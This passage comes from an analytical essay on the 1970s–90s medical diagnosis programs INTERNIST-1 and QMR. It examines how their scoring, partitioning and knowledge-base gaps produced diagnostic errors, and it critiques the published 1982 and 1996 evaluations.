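Separating causes from effects would not have been enough. One of Pople's examples involves portal hypertension, raised pressure in the vein that carries blood to the liver. It can produce varices, swollen veins in the wall of the esophagus. Varices can bleed, and the patient then vomits blood. INTERNIST-1's profile of one form of portal hypertension listed both the varices and the vomited blood. Both are effects of the disease, but portal hypertension explains the vomited blood only if the patient has varices, and the profile could not represent this dependence.

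Suppose a patient with portal hypertension vomits blood, but an examination of the esophagus finds no varices. The program would subtract points from portal hypertension for the missing varices but still add points for the vomited blood. If it then concluded that the patient had portal hypertension, it would mark the blood as explained. But the bleeding might come from a peptic ulcer, which Pople says is not uncommon in patients with cirrhosis, especially alcoholics. The program would no longer count the blood as evidence for an ulcer, even though it was the best reason to look for one.

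Attributing a finding to the wrong disease affects when the program stops as well as what it diagnoses. The program takes a finding off its list of unexplained findings whether the attribution is right or wrong, so it could miss a disease and still finish with no important findings unexplained. Pople warns that a mistaken attribution could stop the program from pursuing further diagnoses even when the mistake had not led to a false diagnosis.

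### Why the program could not see the whole case

Doctors often recognize two problems more easily when the problems make sense together. But INTERNIST-1 could use a relation between two diseases only after it had concluded that the patient had one of them. Miller and colleagues call this limitation tunnel vision.

In another invented case, a patient has a kidney disease and a lung disease. One often causes the other, so each profile has a link to the other disease with a frequency of 3. The kidney disease scores 40 points and a rival kidney disease scores 45. The lung disease scores 35 and a rival lung disease scores 40. If the program concluded either of the true diseases, the other would gain a bonus of 60 points and move well ahead of its rival. But each trails by 5 points, so the program concludes neither and awards no bonus. If its questions don't help, it defers both problems with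 the wrong disease at the top of each list. The program never added up the points for a pair, which would have given the true diseases 135 points, including 60 for their link, and their unconnected rivals 85.

Deferring a problem sometimes helped. The program set the relevant findings aside and turned to another problem. If it solved that one, it could return to the first with the new diagnosis and its link bonuses. Pople says this often worked in practice. It required at least one problem that the program could solve without help from the others, and the patient in the example has no such problem.

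The bonus could also do harm. If the program wrongly diagnosed alcoholic hepatitis, it would give hepatic encephalopathy an unwarranted bonus, and it would keep that bonus even if later evidence counted against the hepatitis.

Pople illustrated the missing overview with a real patient who had leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from animals. The patient was admitted to hospital with a severe fever and an illness that involved the liver, the kidneys and the rest of the body, and had recently been exposed to small wild animals. The hospital's doctors made the correct diagnosis, and Pople didn't consider the case especially hard. He expected most experienced physicians to connect the fever, the affected organs and the exposure to animals from the outset. INTERNIST-1 spent its first few rounds on narrower problems, because at each point its search covered only the group of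 diseases around the leading diagnosis. Although the patient had only one disease, the program had to link the problems in different organs, as it would have had to with several related diseases.

Pople had recognized the weakness by 1977. In *The Formation of Composite Hypotheses in Diagnostic Problem Solving*, he expected an overview to speed up the program in many cases and to prevent missed diagnoses in at least some. In 1982 he still described the harm mainly as lost time. He wrote that the program often began with a wholly inappropriate problem, but that this rarely led to a false conclusion.

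The 1982 test gives some reason to doubt that. Five of the program's 22 definitive diagnoses were wrong, and wrong attribution was its most frequent error. Both accounts could be true, since a program can recover from a bad start and still misattribute a finding later. Pople also drew on hundreds of cases, while the test covered 19 and its wrong diagnoses had several causes. But he gives no count to support "rarely", and the test at least checked the program's diagnoses against known answers.

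### Was the fault in the order or in the profiles?

The error in Case 17-1969 came mostly from the encephalopathy profile. If the profile had marked low potassium as a predisposing factor, the program could have counted it as evidence for encephalopathy without treating it as explained by encephalopathy. The low potassium would then have stayed on the list of unexplained findings, whatever order the diagnoses came in. Diagnosing the cause of the low potassium before the encephalopathy might also have worked, but a disease supported mainly by one laboratory result would seldom have ranked first.

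In the example of diseases A, B and C, better labels would not have helped, because A can cause X and so X belongs among A's effects. The mistake was to attribute X to A before comparing the two explanations. A program that could revise that choice after evaluating B might have corrected the mistake.

Miller and colleagues wanted to describe diseases by intermediate states of the body, such as varices. A disease could then explain a finding only if the program had confirmed the state that produces that finding. This would have stopped portal hypertension from explaining vomited blood in a patient without varices. But a patient can have both varices and an ulcer, and confirming the varices would not show which had bled.

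Miller and colleagues describe only one of their six cases of wrong attribution in detail, so we can't tell how many of the other five a better profile would have prevented. They mainly propose changing the profiles, but Pople's analysis suggests that new profiles would have been hard to use without a new method of reasoning. The builders had deliberately left most causal detail out of the knowledge base to suit a program that handled problems one after another.

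Pople explains why with a patient who is both jaundiced and pale. Hemolytic anemia, in which red blood cells break down too quickly, can cause both by a short route. Cirrhosis can also cause both, but its route to pallor may be long. The scarred liver raises the pressure in the portal vein, varices form and bleed, and the blood loss sends the patient into shock. Even Pople's simplified diagram has nine separate routes between pallor and cirrhosis. A program that has to confirm each step before moving to the next may never find that cirrhosis could explain both findings. If the profile of cirrhosis simply lists jaundice and pallor, the program finds the connection immediately, but it cannot check whether any of the nine routes applies to the patient.

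Pople called it somewhat paradoxical that a program needs the detailed steps to test whether a disease really caused a finding, but having to work through them can prevent it from detecting that one disease explains several findings. Considering every combination at once was also impractical, because by his estimate twenty partial descriptions of a patient's illness could be combined in more than a trillion ways. For CADUCEUS, the planned successor, he therefore proposed to keep the detailed steps, add shortcuts across them, and let the program undo any combination that later evidence contradicted.

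## Why did unusual presentations mislead the program?

A patient with only one disease could also mislead INTERNIST-1 if the disease did not match the program's profile of it. The patient might lack findings that most people with the disease have, or might have findings that the profile did not list. Either lowered the score of the correct disease. The program handled rare findings fairly well if the profile listed them, but it handled cases with missing common findings badly.

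### When common findings are missing

The program subtracts 15 points from a disease's score for each absent finding with a frequency of 4. Two such findings remove 30 points, as many as the disease gains from three present findings with an evoking strength of 2. The published profile of alcoholic hepatitis lists fever, loss of appetite and vomiting, each with a frequency of 4 and an evoking strength of 0. The disease therefore gains 3 points if a patient has all three and loses 45 if the patient has none.

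The program compared diseases by score, so a missing finding did no harm if the competing diseases lost just as many points. It did harm when the finding was less common in a competing disease. For example, a disease that competes with alcoholic hepatitis might cause fever in only a minority of patients (a frequency of 2), and fever might have an evoking strength of 0 for both diseases. If the patient has a fever, each disease gains 1 point, even though the fever is some evidence for alcoholic hepatitis. If the patient has no fever, alcoholic hepatitis loses 15 points and the competing disease loses 4. Asking about fever can therefore only lower the score of alcoholic hepatitis relative to the other disease. If the same is true of loss of appetite and vomiting, then in a patient who has alcoholic hepatitis but none of the three symptoms, the correct diagnosis falls 33 points behind.

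When there were many candidate diseases, the program also tried to rule some out by checking for expected findings that were missing. This removes mostly wrong diseases when the patient is typical, but it can remove the right one when the patient is atypical. The program could bring a disease back if later answers raised its score, but a patient with an unusual form of the disease would give fewer such answers.

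Some diseases have more than one usual form. Alcoholic hepatitis may mainly block the flow of bile inside the liver in one patient and kill large numbers of liver cells in another. The published profile covers both forms in a single list. It gives marked death of liver cells a frequency of 3, or about half of cases, but it cannot record that certain findings tend to occur together. The diagnosis therefore loses points when a patient with one form lacks the features of the other.

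The builders could work around this by splitting a disease with several clinical patterns into separate entries, as Sherman (1981) explains in *A Comparative Study of Computer-Aided Clinical Diagnosis of Birth Defects*. But someone had to recognize the patterns in advance, and each new entry needed its own profile.

### A low score could still win

INTERNIST-1 had one advantage with atypical patients. It chose a diagnosis only by how far its score led those of competing diseases, so a disease that had lost many points for missing findings could still be chosen if the others fitted even worse.

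This rule did slightly better than a fixed threshold on birth defects in Sherman's thesis, which compared INTERNIST with the Present Illness Program (PIP), another diagnostic program of the period. The original programs used such different medical data that nobody could tell whether a difference in performance came from the method or the data, so Sherman built new versions of both that shared one database.

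A fixed threshold works less well on incomplete or unusual cases because it requires a good match in absolute terms. That may explain some of its failures, but we can't tell from the totals whether those patients had unusual presentations. The INTERNIST rule, however, can choose a disease that fits the patient badly because nothing else on the list fits better.

The program's classification of diseases helped somewhat with incomplete cases. Sherman describes how the program built a profile for a general category, such as disease of the liver cells, from the diseases within it. The profile contained only the findings that all those diseases shared, and gave each finding the lowest frequency it had in any of them. If a finding had a frequency of 4 in one liver disease and 2 in another, the profile used 2, and the category lost only 4 points when the finding was absent. The program could keep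 the category on its list while the patient's findings did not distinguish between the diseases in it. This was useful when little was known yet about a patient, but less so when the patient was unusual, because a single odd finding that belonged to one disease in the category was enough to distinguish that disease from the others.

### When the patient has something unexpected

The long profiles made some allowance for odd findings. Alcoholic hepatitis rarely causes colicky pain, which comes and goes in waves, but its profile lists the pain with a frequency of 1 and an evoking strength of 1. The pain adds 4 points to the score when present and subtracts only 1 when absent. The profile gives a low white-cell count the same values. Neither finding would count against the diagnosis in a patient who had it.

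Myers's demand for reports from two separate groups kept mistakes and coincidences out of the knowledge base, but it also excluded some of the rarest true presentations.

New diseases were also a problem, because at first their profiles had to be based on isolated case reports. Miller gives the example of Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia that doctors first recognized in 1976–77. Myers reviewed its profile from scratch after larger series of patients appeared around 1979–80. Miller considers such series a more reliable guide to the range of a disease than single cases. A patient's findings might therefore fail to match the profile only because it was based on the first few patients.

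A finding that was not on a disease's profile lowered the disease's score, and it could also change which diseases the program treated as competitors. For the invented patient with jaundice, an enlarged liver and sharp chest pain, hepatitis and gallstones competed because hepatitis explained everything that gallstones did. If the hepatitis also causes colicky pain, which in this example is on the profile for gallstones but not on the one for hepatitis, then hepatitis leaves the chest pain and the colicky pain unexplained, while gallstones leave the chest pain and the enlarged liver unexplained. Neither set of unexplained findings contains the other, so the program treats hepatitis and gallstones as diseases the patient may have together.

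An unusual symptom of one disease could lead the program to falsely diagnose a second. It might correctly conclude hepatitis, then also diagnose gallstones to explain the colicky pain. Even without an obvious candidate like gallstones, one unexplained finding with an import of 3 was enough to keep the program searching for another disease.

The routine tests of the knowledge base protected performance on typical cases more than on unusual ones. As soon as a profile was finished, Myers tried it on what Miller calls a "blatantly 'classic case'", made up from descriptions in standard textbooks. Harder cases from published CPCs and local practice followed, and the group eventually analyzed about 2,000 cases. To check that changes had done no damage, however, it reran the complete series of classic cases every two or three years. A change that made the program worse on unusual patients could pass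 that check.

### Counting one abnormality several times

The profile of alcoholic hepatitis lists five findings that excess bilirubin can cause. One is a raised blood level of conjugated bilirubin, which the liver has made soluble in water. Some of the excess passes into the urine, so blood and urine tests detect the same abnormality. The program awarded 10 points for each positive result.

| Finding in alcoholic hepatitis | Points if present | Points if absent |
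|---|---|---|
| Raised conjugated bilirubin in the blood | +10 | −15 |
| Bilirubin in the urine | +10 | −15 |
| Jaundice | +4 | −7 |
| Dark urine | +4 | −7 |
| Pale stools | +4 | −4 |
| **Total** | **+32** | **−48** |

These combinations occurred in practice. The woman in Case 30-1969 had all five findings, and the program listed all five under chronic active hepatitis.

Miller and colleagues discuss the double counting of findings that are present. The scoring rule also double-counted absent findings, which had a larger effect on atypical patients. A patient whose alcoholic hepatitis has not affected the bilirubin differs from the usual patient in only one respect, but the disease can lose 48 points for it. Its score is then 80 points lower than in the usual patient, a difference equal to the weight of a pathognomonic finding.

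Double counting favored the most common explanation for a set of findings. Suppose a common disease is the usual cause of a finding, with an evoking strength of 3, and a rare disease is an unusual cause, with a strength of 1. The finding gives the common disease 20 points and the rare one 4, a lead of 16. If the record lists the same abnormality as three findings with these ratings, the lead grows to 48 points, and the program enters pursuing mode and looks for further support for the common disease. With six such findings, the lead is 96 points, and the program concludes that the patient has the common disease, even though all six findings reflect a single abnormality.

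Even unrelated findings favored common diseases to some extent. Miller compares the evoking strength to a positive predictive value, the proportion of people with a finding who have the disease, which is higher when the disease is common. A standard probability calculation counts how common a disease is only once, at the start. INTERNIST-1 had no separate figure for this, so it was included in the evoking strengths and counted again with each new finding. When a rare disease resembled a common one, the program was therefore biased toward the common one, and this bias could grow as more findings were recorded.

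The intermediate states that Miller and colleagues proposed would also have reduced the double counting. If abnormal handling of bilirubin were one such state, a disease that caused it would receive points for it once, however many tests had detected it. Sherman had raised the general issue a year earlier. He thought that where findings affect one another's meaning, a program might also need information about physiology and anatomy, though he pointed out that programs that simply match findings to diseases need much less knowledge and are easier to build.

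### Where the trouble is and how bad it is

A program can often diagnose a typical case without exact details of location or severity because many other findings point to the disease. In an atypical case, it may have little other evidence.

INTERNIST-1's vocabulary included locations. An official phrase began with the part of the body, followed by the kind of finding and any further description, as in "abdomen pain right upper quadrant". But the program used each phrase only as a whole entry in the profiles. Sherman likens findings to atoms, the indivisible symbols of the programming language LISP, because the program did not build them from smaller parts. It could not use the phrases to work out that pain and tenderness in the right upper abdomen were in the same place, or which organs lay nearby.

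In Case 23-1969, the program named a hepatoma instead of pancreatitis because it could not tell which organ was pressing on the stomach. The pancreas lies behind the stomach, while most of the liver lies above it and to the right, so the direction of the pressure gives a doctor a clue to which organ is responsible. The builders could have added a separate finding for each organ's pressure on the stomach, but that would not have helped with a patient who had something pressing on the bowel or a bile duct. Miller contrasts the program with neurologists, who work out where in the nervous system the damage must be before asking what caused it.

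The failure involving low blood potassium looks easier to repair than the other failure over severity in the 1982 test. The import rating didn't help because it belonged to the finding as worded and did not change with the patient's actual result. The builders had dealt with this problem for some tests by dividing the results into ranges. For example, the profile of alcoholic hepatitis has three entries for SGOT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells. A result between 40 and 400 adds 10 points, while a result above 400 adds only 4. The builders could in principle have divided low potassium in the same way.

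The other failure concerned how badly disseminated vasculitis had affected an organ system, and it is harder to repair. A doctor judges this from several findings together, and no single test result can represent it. According to Miller, few published case series tried to describe how severe an illness became, and those who reported cases had no standard way to do so. A contributor who wanted to add severity to a profile would often have had no reliable source to draw on.

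### How the user entered the case

A disease's score also depended on which findings the user entered. Alcoholic hepatitis has separate entries for acute abdominal pain, non-colicky abdominal pain, and abdominal pain in the right upper quadrant, each worth 4 points. For the same complaint, one user might enter all three and add 12 points, while another might enter only the location and add 4.

The more unusual the presentation, the more the result depends on which normal findings the user records, because there are fewer typical findings to outweigh them. For example, recording that the patient has no fever, no vomiting and a good appetite lowers the score for alcoholic hepatitis by 45 points. Unreported findings do not affect the score, so a user who omits these three avoids the reduction unless the program asks about them. Unusual features are also more likely to have no exact phrase in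 the vocabulary, so the user must choose the nearest phrase or omit the feature.

Two studies by the Pittsburgh group examined how users differed. In *User Variability in Abstracting and Entering Printed Case Histories* (Bankowitz, Blumenfeld and colleagues, 1987), six physicians entered nine published CPCs into QMR. All six already knew the program and worked from the same printed text, so differences in their entries could not come from the patient or the examination. *A prospective analysis of inter-rater agreement* (Bankowitz, Miller and Janosky, 1991) compared the QMR terms that a physician and a physician's assistant chose for 19 inpatients.

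Later diagnostic tools have had the same problem. *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* examined websites that suggest diagnoses from a list of symptoms, and found that individual testers entered written cases inconsistently. Testers working freely also agreed less often on the outcome than a group working under restrictions. Many evaluations of these websites have used only one tester per case, so they cannot show how much the result depends on the tester.

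The 1982 test of INTERNIST-1 has the same weakness. Miller and colleagues report one set of results for the 19 cases, and none of their eight error types covers a finding that the user left out or described with the wrong phrase.

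## How much did the missing sense of time matter?

INTERNIST-1 had no way to represent time. The user entered the whole illness as a single list of findings, which did not record their order or how far apart they were. QMR worked the same way. Doctors often recognize a disease by the order and pace at which its findings appear, so the single list looks like a serious handicap. An experiment in the 1990s found no clear loss of accuracy from it, but the experiment was too small to rule out a large loss.

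### One list for the whole illness

Miller illustrates the problem with two patients who both have pain in the lower right of the abdomen. One has acute appendicitis. The pain starts around the navel, pain in the lower right follows several hours later, and a fever develops within hours after that. The other has Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, and has had a fever and pain in the lower right for a long time before developing pain around the navel. The two lists of findings would differ only in that the user would enter "abdomen pain acute" for the appendicitis and "abdomen pain chronic" for the Crohn's disease.

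That entry could still affect the diagnosis. If acute pain had an evoking strength of 3 for appendicitis, for example, it would add 20 points. But the shift of the pain from the navel to the lower right, a classic sign of appendicitis, would add none. The entry also doesn't show which pain is acute. In the patient with Crohn's disease, the pain around the navel is new, so a user might reasonably enter both "acute" and "chronic". That patient's list would then contain everything on the list for appendicitis.

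The published transcript of Case 30-1969 has a similar gap. In it, Miller and colleagues note that the user had to combine all the findings into one list, regardless of when they had appeared. The woman had once had thyroid surgery and now had a lopsided swelling of the thyroid. Her doctors would want to know whether the swelling had grown since the operation, but the program had no way to record the answer.

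A diagnostic program may need the order of events, the time between them, and how long ago they happened. Kohane's *Temporal Reasoning in Medical Expert Systems* (1987) describes a patient whose record mentions a blood transfusion, abdominal pain and jaundice. Together these suggest hepatitis B caught from the transfusion. A program that doesn't represent time has to consider that diagnosis even if the jaundice occurred just after birth, the pain followed an appendix operation, and the transfusion came during a later cesarean section. A program that recorded the order could drop it. But if the transfusion came one day before the jaundice, the order fits and the diagnosis is still implausible, because the virus takes much longer than a day to cause illness. How long ago the events happened also matters, since jaundice from 20 years ago is unlikely to be the main clue to the patient's present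 illness.

Kohane mainly argues that knowing when symptoms occurred lets a program rule out wrong diagnoses. Without that information, the program has to work through a longer list and may ask for tests that cost money and can harm the patient. Dates can also expose mistakes in the history. In Kohane's invented consultation, a mother says that her son became fussy on a Sunday and began breathing rapidly two days later. She then says both that he stopped eating on Monday and that he stopped on the day the rapid breathing began, which was Tuesday. A program that stored these times could detect the contradiction and ask her about it, whereas INTERNIST-1 would have recorded only the symptoms.

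### What the wording of a finding could convey

INTERNIST-1 received some information about time, because its builders had written it into the official phrases. In Case 30-1969 the user entered "dyspnea abrupt onset" for sudden breathlessness. The profile of alcoholic hepatitis distinguishes recent drinking from chronic alcoholism. The program handled these phrases like any others. The user judged whether the onset was abrupt or the drinking recent, and the program received only a yes or a no.

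In *A Temporal Analysis of QMR*, Aliferis, Cooper, Miller and three colleagues (1996) call this implicit time. A system with explicit time would itself place findings at points or intervals in time and draw conclusions from their positions. In the first phase of the study, they examined all 4,431 findings in QMR and classified 776 of them, or 17.5%, as temporal. They were surprised by how varied these were and sorted them into 116 types, including symptoms that recur, diseases that progress rapidly, and functions that get worse after a procedure.

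Their definition of "temporal" was broad, however. The most common type, a history of some disease, made up 11.2% of the temporal findings. A family history also counted, although it doesn't show when the patient's own illness began. Only 5.5% of the temporal findings mentioned a unit of time, such as minutes or hours. *A temporal analysis of QMR* (Aliferis, Cooper and Bankowitz, 1994), an earlier conference paper on the same project, grouped the findings by the kind of reasoning they involved. "History of" accounted for 42.6% and "history of recent" for 12.7%. Much of QMR's temporal vocabulary therefore placed an event in the past without specifying how long ago it happened.

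A fixed phrase could express order, an interval, a rate of change or a recurrence, but only if the builders had anticipated the need. QMR had a few findings for symptoms that move around the body, so the builders could have added one for the shifting pain of appendicitis. Users could not build such a finding from existing parts. Aliferis and colleagues point out that QMR offered time qualifiers for some findings but not others. For example, it could record that certain diseases and abnormal findings had recently worsened, but it had no general way to record that a symptom had worsened.

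Later programs had a similar problem. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Cahan and Cimino, 2017) gives the example of chest pain and breathlessness. If both appear during exercise, they suggest angina, pain from a poor blood supply to the heart. If the breathlessness comes before the pain, the cause may be a collapsed lung or a blocked blood vessel in the lung. A program given only the two symptoms, and not their timing, cannot distinguish these cases. Some programs have a ready-made entry for chest pain typical of angina, but Cahan and Cimino consider such entries too rigid and too few to solve the problem.

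Aliferis and colleagues also listed 20 uses of time in patients' records that QMR's vocabulary could not express. Some concerned treatment, such as a plan to change a drug if the patient had not improved by a certain date. Others described the illness itself: a series of laboratory measurements, a symptom that came and went, the difference between new and old findings. They thought these gaps would not make QMR worse at diagnosis, because most of the missing patterns were not specific to diagnosis.

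This claim is hard to accept for laboratory measurements. Kohane's example is SGOT, a liver enzyme that damaged heart muscle also releases. Its level in the blood peaks 24 to 48 hours after a heart attack, so repeated measurements can help a doctor tell whether the attack is still in its early stages. INTERNIST-1 recorded SGOT only as a range, so it recorded a result of 200 the same way whether the level was rising or falling.

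### An experiment on 105 patients

The second phase of the 1996 study asked whether QMR's handling of time made its diagnoses less accurate. Aliferis and colleagues compared QMR's performance on two groups of patients. If the program's handling of time was a handicap, it should do worse on patients whose records contained more information about time. The ideal test would have been to run the same cases through one program with and without explicit reasoning about time, but no program covering general internal medicine could reason that way, and adding the ability to QMR was not feasible.

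The study used 105 consecutive patients from a recent evaluation of QMR, all admitted to a university hospital in Pittsburgh. They were more like ordinary hospital patients than those in the CPC cases of the 1982 test. Experienced QMR users had already translated their records into the program's vocabulary. Aliferis divided each patient's history and physical examination into the smallest statements that still had clinical meaning, then calculated what percentage of them referred to time. He did this without knowing whether QMR had reached the right diagnosis. The median percentage divided the patients into a high group and a low group.

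Aliferis and colleagues counted QMR as successful if the patient's main discharge diagnosis, or one clinically close to it, appeared anywhere on its list. They report much the same results when counting only the top 20% of the list. They excluded 35 patients for reasons such as missing information, a diagnosis that QMR did not contain, or a case that was mainly about treatment, which left 70 patients.

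The odds of a correct diagnosis in the high group were 0.70 times the odds in the low group (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 1.83). If QMR found the diagnosis in 60% of the low group, for example, an odds ratio of 0.70 would mean it found the diagnosis in about 51% of the high group, with an interval from 29% to 73%. QMR could therefore have done much worse in the high group, equally well, or better.

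The study also examined other features that might make a case harder, again by comparing high and low groups.

| Feature of the case | Odds ratio for a correct diagnosis | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More statements about time | 0.70 | 0.27–1.83 |
| Rarer main diagnosis | 0.71 | 0.26–1.94 |
| Longer case | 0.60 | 0.23–1.57 |
| More uncertain statements | 3.06 | 1.15–8.13 |
| More statements about location | 2.36 | 0.89–6.23 |
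| More statements about causes | 0.63 | 0.40–1.63 |
| More diseases | 0.54 | 0.05–6.25 |
| More levels of reasoning | 0.74 | 0.25–2.18 |

Aliferis and colleagues describe all these associations as statistically nonsignificant, but the interval for uncertain statements excludes 1. Taken at face value, this result means QMR did better when the record was less certain. It may well be due to chance, since eight independent comparisons would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. The figure for patients with more diseases suggests lower accuracy, as one would expect from INTERNIST-1's errors, but its interval is too wide to support a conclusion.

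The figure for location casts doubt on the method. QMR's knowledge base could not support reasoning about anatomy, yet the program tended to do better on cases with more statements about location. This does not show that anatomical reasoning is unnecessary, because records with many such statements may describe the patient more thoroughly, or describe a disease that is easier to recognize. The same could be true of records with many statements about time, and any benefit from the extra detail could hide the harm done by QMR's inability to reason about time.

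A further analysis was designed to separate the effect of time from the effects of the other features. In the most probable model, accuracy depended on the amount of information about time together with the number of diseases, the uncertainty and the amount of information about location. The estimated chance of a correct diagnosis was 17% for cases high in all four features and 80% for cases with a lot of information about time, many diseases and little uncertainty. No consistent pattern emerged for time, but four features with two levels each make 16 combinations, and there were fewer than five patients per combination on average.

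The paper's abstract concludes that QMR's way of encoding time "does not induce a diagnostic performance penalty", but the data are too weak to support that conclusion. In another calculation, Aliferis and colleagues began by treating every possible success rate in each group as equally likely. They then estimated a probability of about 76% that the odds of success were lower in the high group (an odds ratio below 1), and about 25% that they were less than half as good (an odds ratio below 0.5). On those figures, a penalty is more likely than not.

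The body of the paper is more careful. It acknowledges the small sample and low statistical power, and says that finding a diagnosis somewhere on a list is far from an ideal measure of clinical value. It also describes the study as practically a best case, because skilled users had entered the findings. The 1994 conference paper reports the same 105 patients, 35 exclusions and odds ratio, so it does not provide independent confirmation. However, it states more directly that the project set out to test whether a human user could do the reasoning about time instead of the program.

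### Does the experiment contradict the earlier claims?

In 1982, Miller and colleagues listed the lack of temporal reasoning among the causes of INTERNIST-1's errors. Aliferis and colleagues thought that many people had read too much into this. The claim was based on three of the 19 cases, and they calculated a 99% confidence interval of 2% to 47% for that proportion. The cases were also unusually difficult. Both objections are fair, and the claim is hard to check because the 1982 paper gives examples of failures involving anatomy, severity and wrong attribution, but none involving time. The objection about sample size also applies to the 1996 result.

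The two findings are compatible because the 1982 tally identified a cause of particular errors, while the 1996 experiment estimated an average effect across a group of patients. If the order of events decides the diagnosis in only a few cases, the program can fail in those cases without much effect on its overall accuracy. The experiment was also poorly suited to finding such cases because it counted statements about time whether or not they mattered to the diagnosis. A short record of appendicitis may contain one sequence of events that determines the diagnosis, yet have a lower count than a long record with dozens of dates that a doctor could ignore.

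Kohane argued that a knowledge base without the course of a disease omits "useful diagnostic knowledge", chiefly because a program could use that knowledge to discard wrong diagnoses. The 1996 experiment measured whether the right diagnosis was on QMR's list. QMR would get full credit for a list that included the right diagnosis, even if hepatitis B was also on it and the timing made hepatitis B impossible. The experiment therefore could not show how many wrong diagnoses a program with a sense of time would have removed. Kohane used examples to show that time can matter, but did not measure how often it does. Thirty years later, Cahan and Cimino still considered this hard to estimate.

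Examples of failure don't prove that representing time explicitly would have improved QMR overall. Aliferis and colleagues point out that an imperfect method of reasoning about time might make a program get some diagnoses wrong that it would otherwise get right. It would also take a lot of computation. Kohane's own program stored a minimum and a maximum interval between pairs of events, and the calculations grew so quickly with the number of events that the program had to divide the events into clusters. In *A new formalism for temporal modeling in medical decision-support systems*, Aliferis and Cooper proposed representing time explicitly in some parts of a disease model and leaving it implicit in others, to save both computation and the work of collecting medical knowledge.

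Collecting knowledge about the timing of symptoms may have been a greater obstacle than writing a program that could use it. According to Miller, published case series were a poor guide to the time course of an illness, as they were to its severity, so Myers would often have had no reliable figures to enter.

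## What happened when the disease was missing from the knowledge base?

Every major disease in the 19 cases of the 1982 test had a profile in INTERNIST-1's knowledge base, but a doctor with an undiagnosed patient could not count on that. Roughly a quarter of the diseases in internal medicine had no profile, and the program was certain to miss these because it could name only diseases that had one. Under its published rules, it could also diagnose the wrong disease, in some cases without asking any questions.

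### How much of internal medicine the profiles covered

In 1982, Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base included 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses of internal medicine. They don't explain the estimate, but with a little over 500 profiles, it implies a total of about 700 diseases. *The INTERNIST-1/QUICK MEDICAL REFERENCE Project* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 1986) reports 570 profiled diseases. *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (Henrion, 2013) describes a version from around 1990 that contained 576 of an estimated 750 diseases, or 77%. That version took about 25 person-years of work. At the same average rate, the other 174 diseases would have taken seven or eight more.

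These percentages are shares of diseases rather than patients, so a common disease counts the same as a rare one. If the missing diseases were mostly rare, far fewer than a quarter of ordinary patients would have had one. The gaps probably mattered more in published CPCs, which favor rare diseases.

### The 23 cases left out of the test

Project members who had read the final diagnoses reviewed 42 cases and kept 19 for the test. They removed the other 23 because each had at least one major diagnosis with no profile in the knowledge base. Miller and colleagues argue that such a case "would not be a fair test", since the program cannot conclude a diagnosis it has no profile for.

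Incomplete coverage also explains why so few cases qualified. If the knowledge base covers 75% of diagnoses and a case has three major ones, the chance that all three are covered is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. At that rate, about 18 of the 42 cases would qualify, close to the actual 19. At the lower estimate of 70% coverage, the chance falls to 34%, or about 14 cases.

The same arithmetic shows that the testers were more likely to exclude patients with many diseases, the patients for whom the builders had designed the program. With 75% coverage, a case with one major diagnosis has a 75% chance of qualifying, but a case with four has only a 32% chance. The 19 remaining cases averaged 2.3 major diagnoses each, fewer than the three in the builders' calculation. The selection could explain this difference, although the figure of three was only an assumption.

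Miller and colleagues say, without giving figures, that the excluded diagnoses were neither rarer nor more complex than the ones they tested. Even if this is true of the individual diagnoses, the excluded patients could still have had more diagnoses each.

Excluding these cases makes sense for testing the program's method of reasoning, because the builders can't learn anything about their scoring or partition rules from its failure to name a disease that has no profile. But a doctor who wants to know how often the program would be right needs to count those failures too. If the testers had kept all 42 cases, INTERNIST-1 would have missed at least one major diagnosis in each of the 23 they removed, for a total of at least 41 missed diagnoses instead of 18.

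The paper doesn't give the number of diagnoses in the 23 excluded cases, so the success rate for all 42 cases can't be calculated. If, for example, each excluded case had three major diagnoses, one of them unlisted, and the program found the listed ones as often as it did in the test, it would have found about 52 of 112 diagnoses across all 42 cases, or 46%, compared with the reported 58%. This estimate may be too high, because the findings of an unlisted disease could also have interfered with the diagnosis of the listed ones.

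The test doesn't show what INTERNIST-1 would have done with findings caused by an unlisted disease. It might have left them unexplained, deferred a diagnosis and listed wrong candidates, or diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have. The difference would matter to a doctor deciding on treatment. All 11 reported wrong diagnoses came from cases in which the right major diagnoses were in the program's knowledge base.

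Even the 19 cases may have included diseases missing from the knowledge base, because the testers required profiles only for the major diagnoses. A minor disease without a profile could have produced findings that the program attributed to something else. The published list of errors has no category for this kind of mistake.

### How one unlisted disease could become two wrong ones

Miller and colleagues define a problem area as a closed set of diagnoses, meaning that the right one is assumed to be in the set. This assumption allows diagnosis by exclusion. If a patient must have one of three diseases and the evidence rules out two, the patient has the third. The reasoning fails if the patient has a fourth disease outside the set, and INTERNIST-1 had no candidate that stood for "some other disease".

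An invented patient has one disease, which has no profile. It causes four findings, each with an import of 3. Disease D's profile lists the first two findings, disease E's lists the third, and no profile lists the fourth. No other disease is a serious candidate, and no expected findings are known to be absent. The table's last column gives the score the real disease would have received if it had a profile listing all four findings with an evoking strength of 2.

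| | Disease D | Disease E | Real disease, if it had a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 1 | +10 | −10 | +10 |
| Finding 2 | +4 | −10 | +10 |
| Finding 3 | −10 | +10 | +10 |
| Finding 4 | −10 | −10 | +10 |
| **Total** | **−6** | **−20** | **+40** |

Without that profile, D ranks first, with a score of −6. D leaves findings 3 and 4 unexplained, and E leaves findings 1, 2 and 4 unexplained. Neither set contains the other, so under the partition rule the program does not treat D and E as competitors. D is therefore alone in its problem area, and the program concludes it immediately despite its negative score.

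The program then marks findings 1 and 2 as explained and starts again with the other two. E now gains 10 points for finding 3 and loses 10 for finding 4, so its score is 0. It has no competitors, so the program concludes E as well. The program has now diagnosed two diseases that the patient does not have. It asked no questions because it asks them only when a leading disease has competitors. Under the 1982 scoring rules, this would count as three errors: one missed diagnosis and two wrong definitive diagnoses.

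If the real disease had a profile, it would explain every finding. Its set of unexplained findings would be empty, and an empty set is a subset of every other set, so the real disease would compete with both D and E. It would score 46 points higher than D, and the program would enter pursuing mode and ask about findings specific to it. A missing profile therefore removes the right answer, and with it the only competitor that would have stopped the program from treating D and E as separate diseases.

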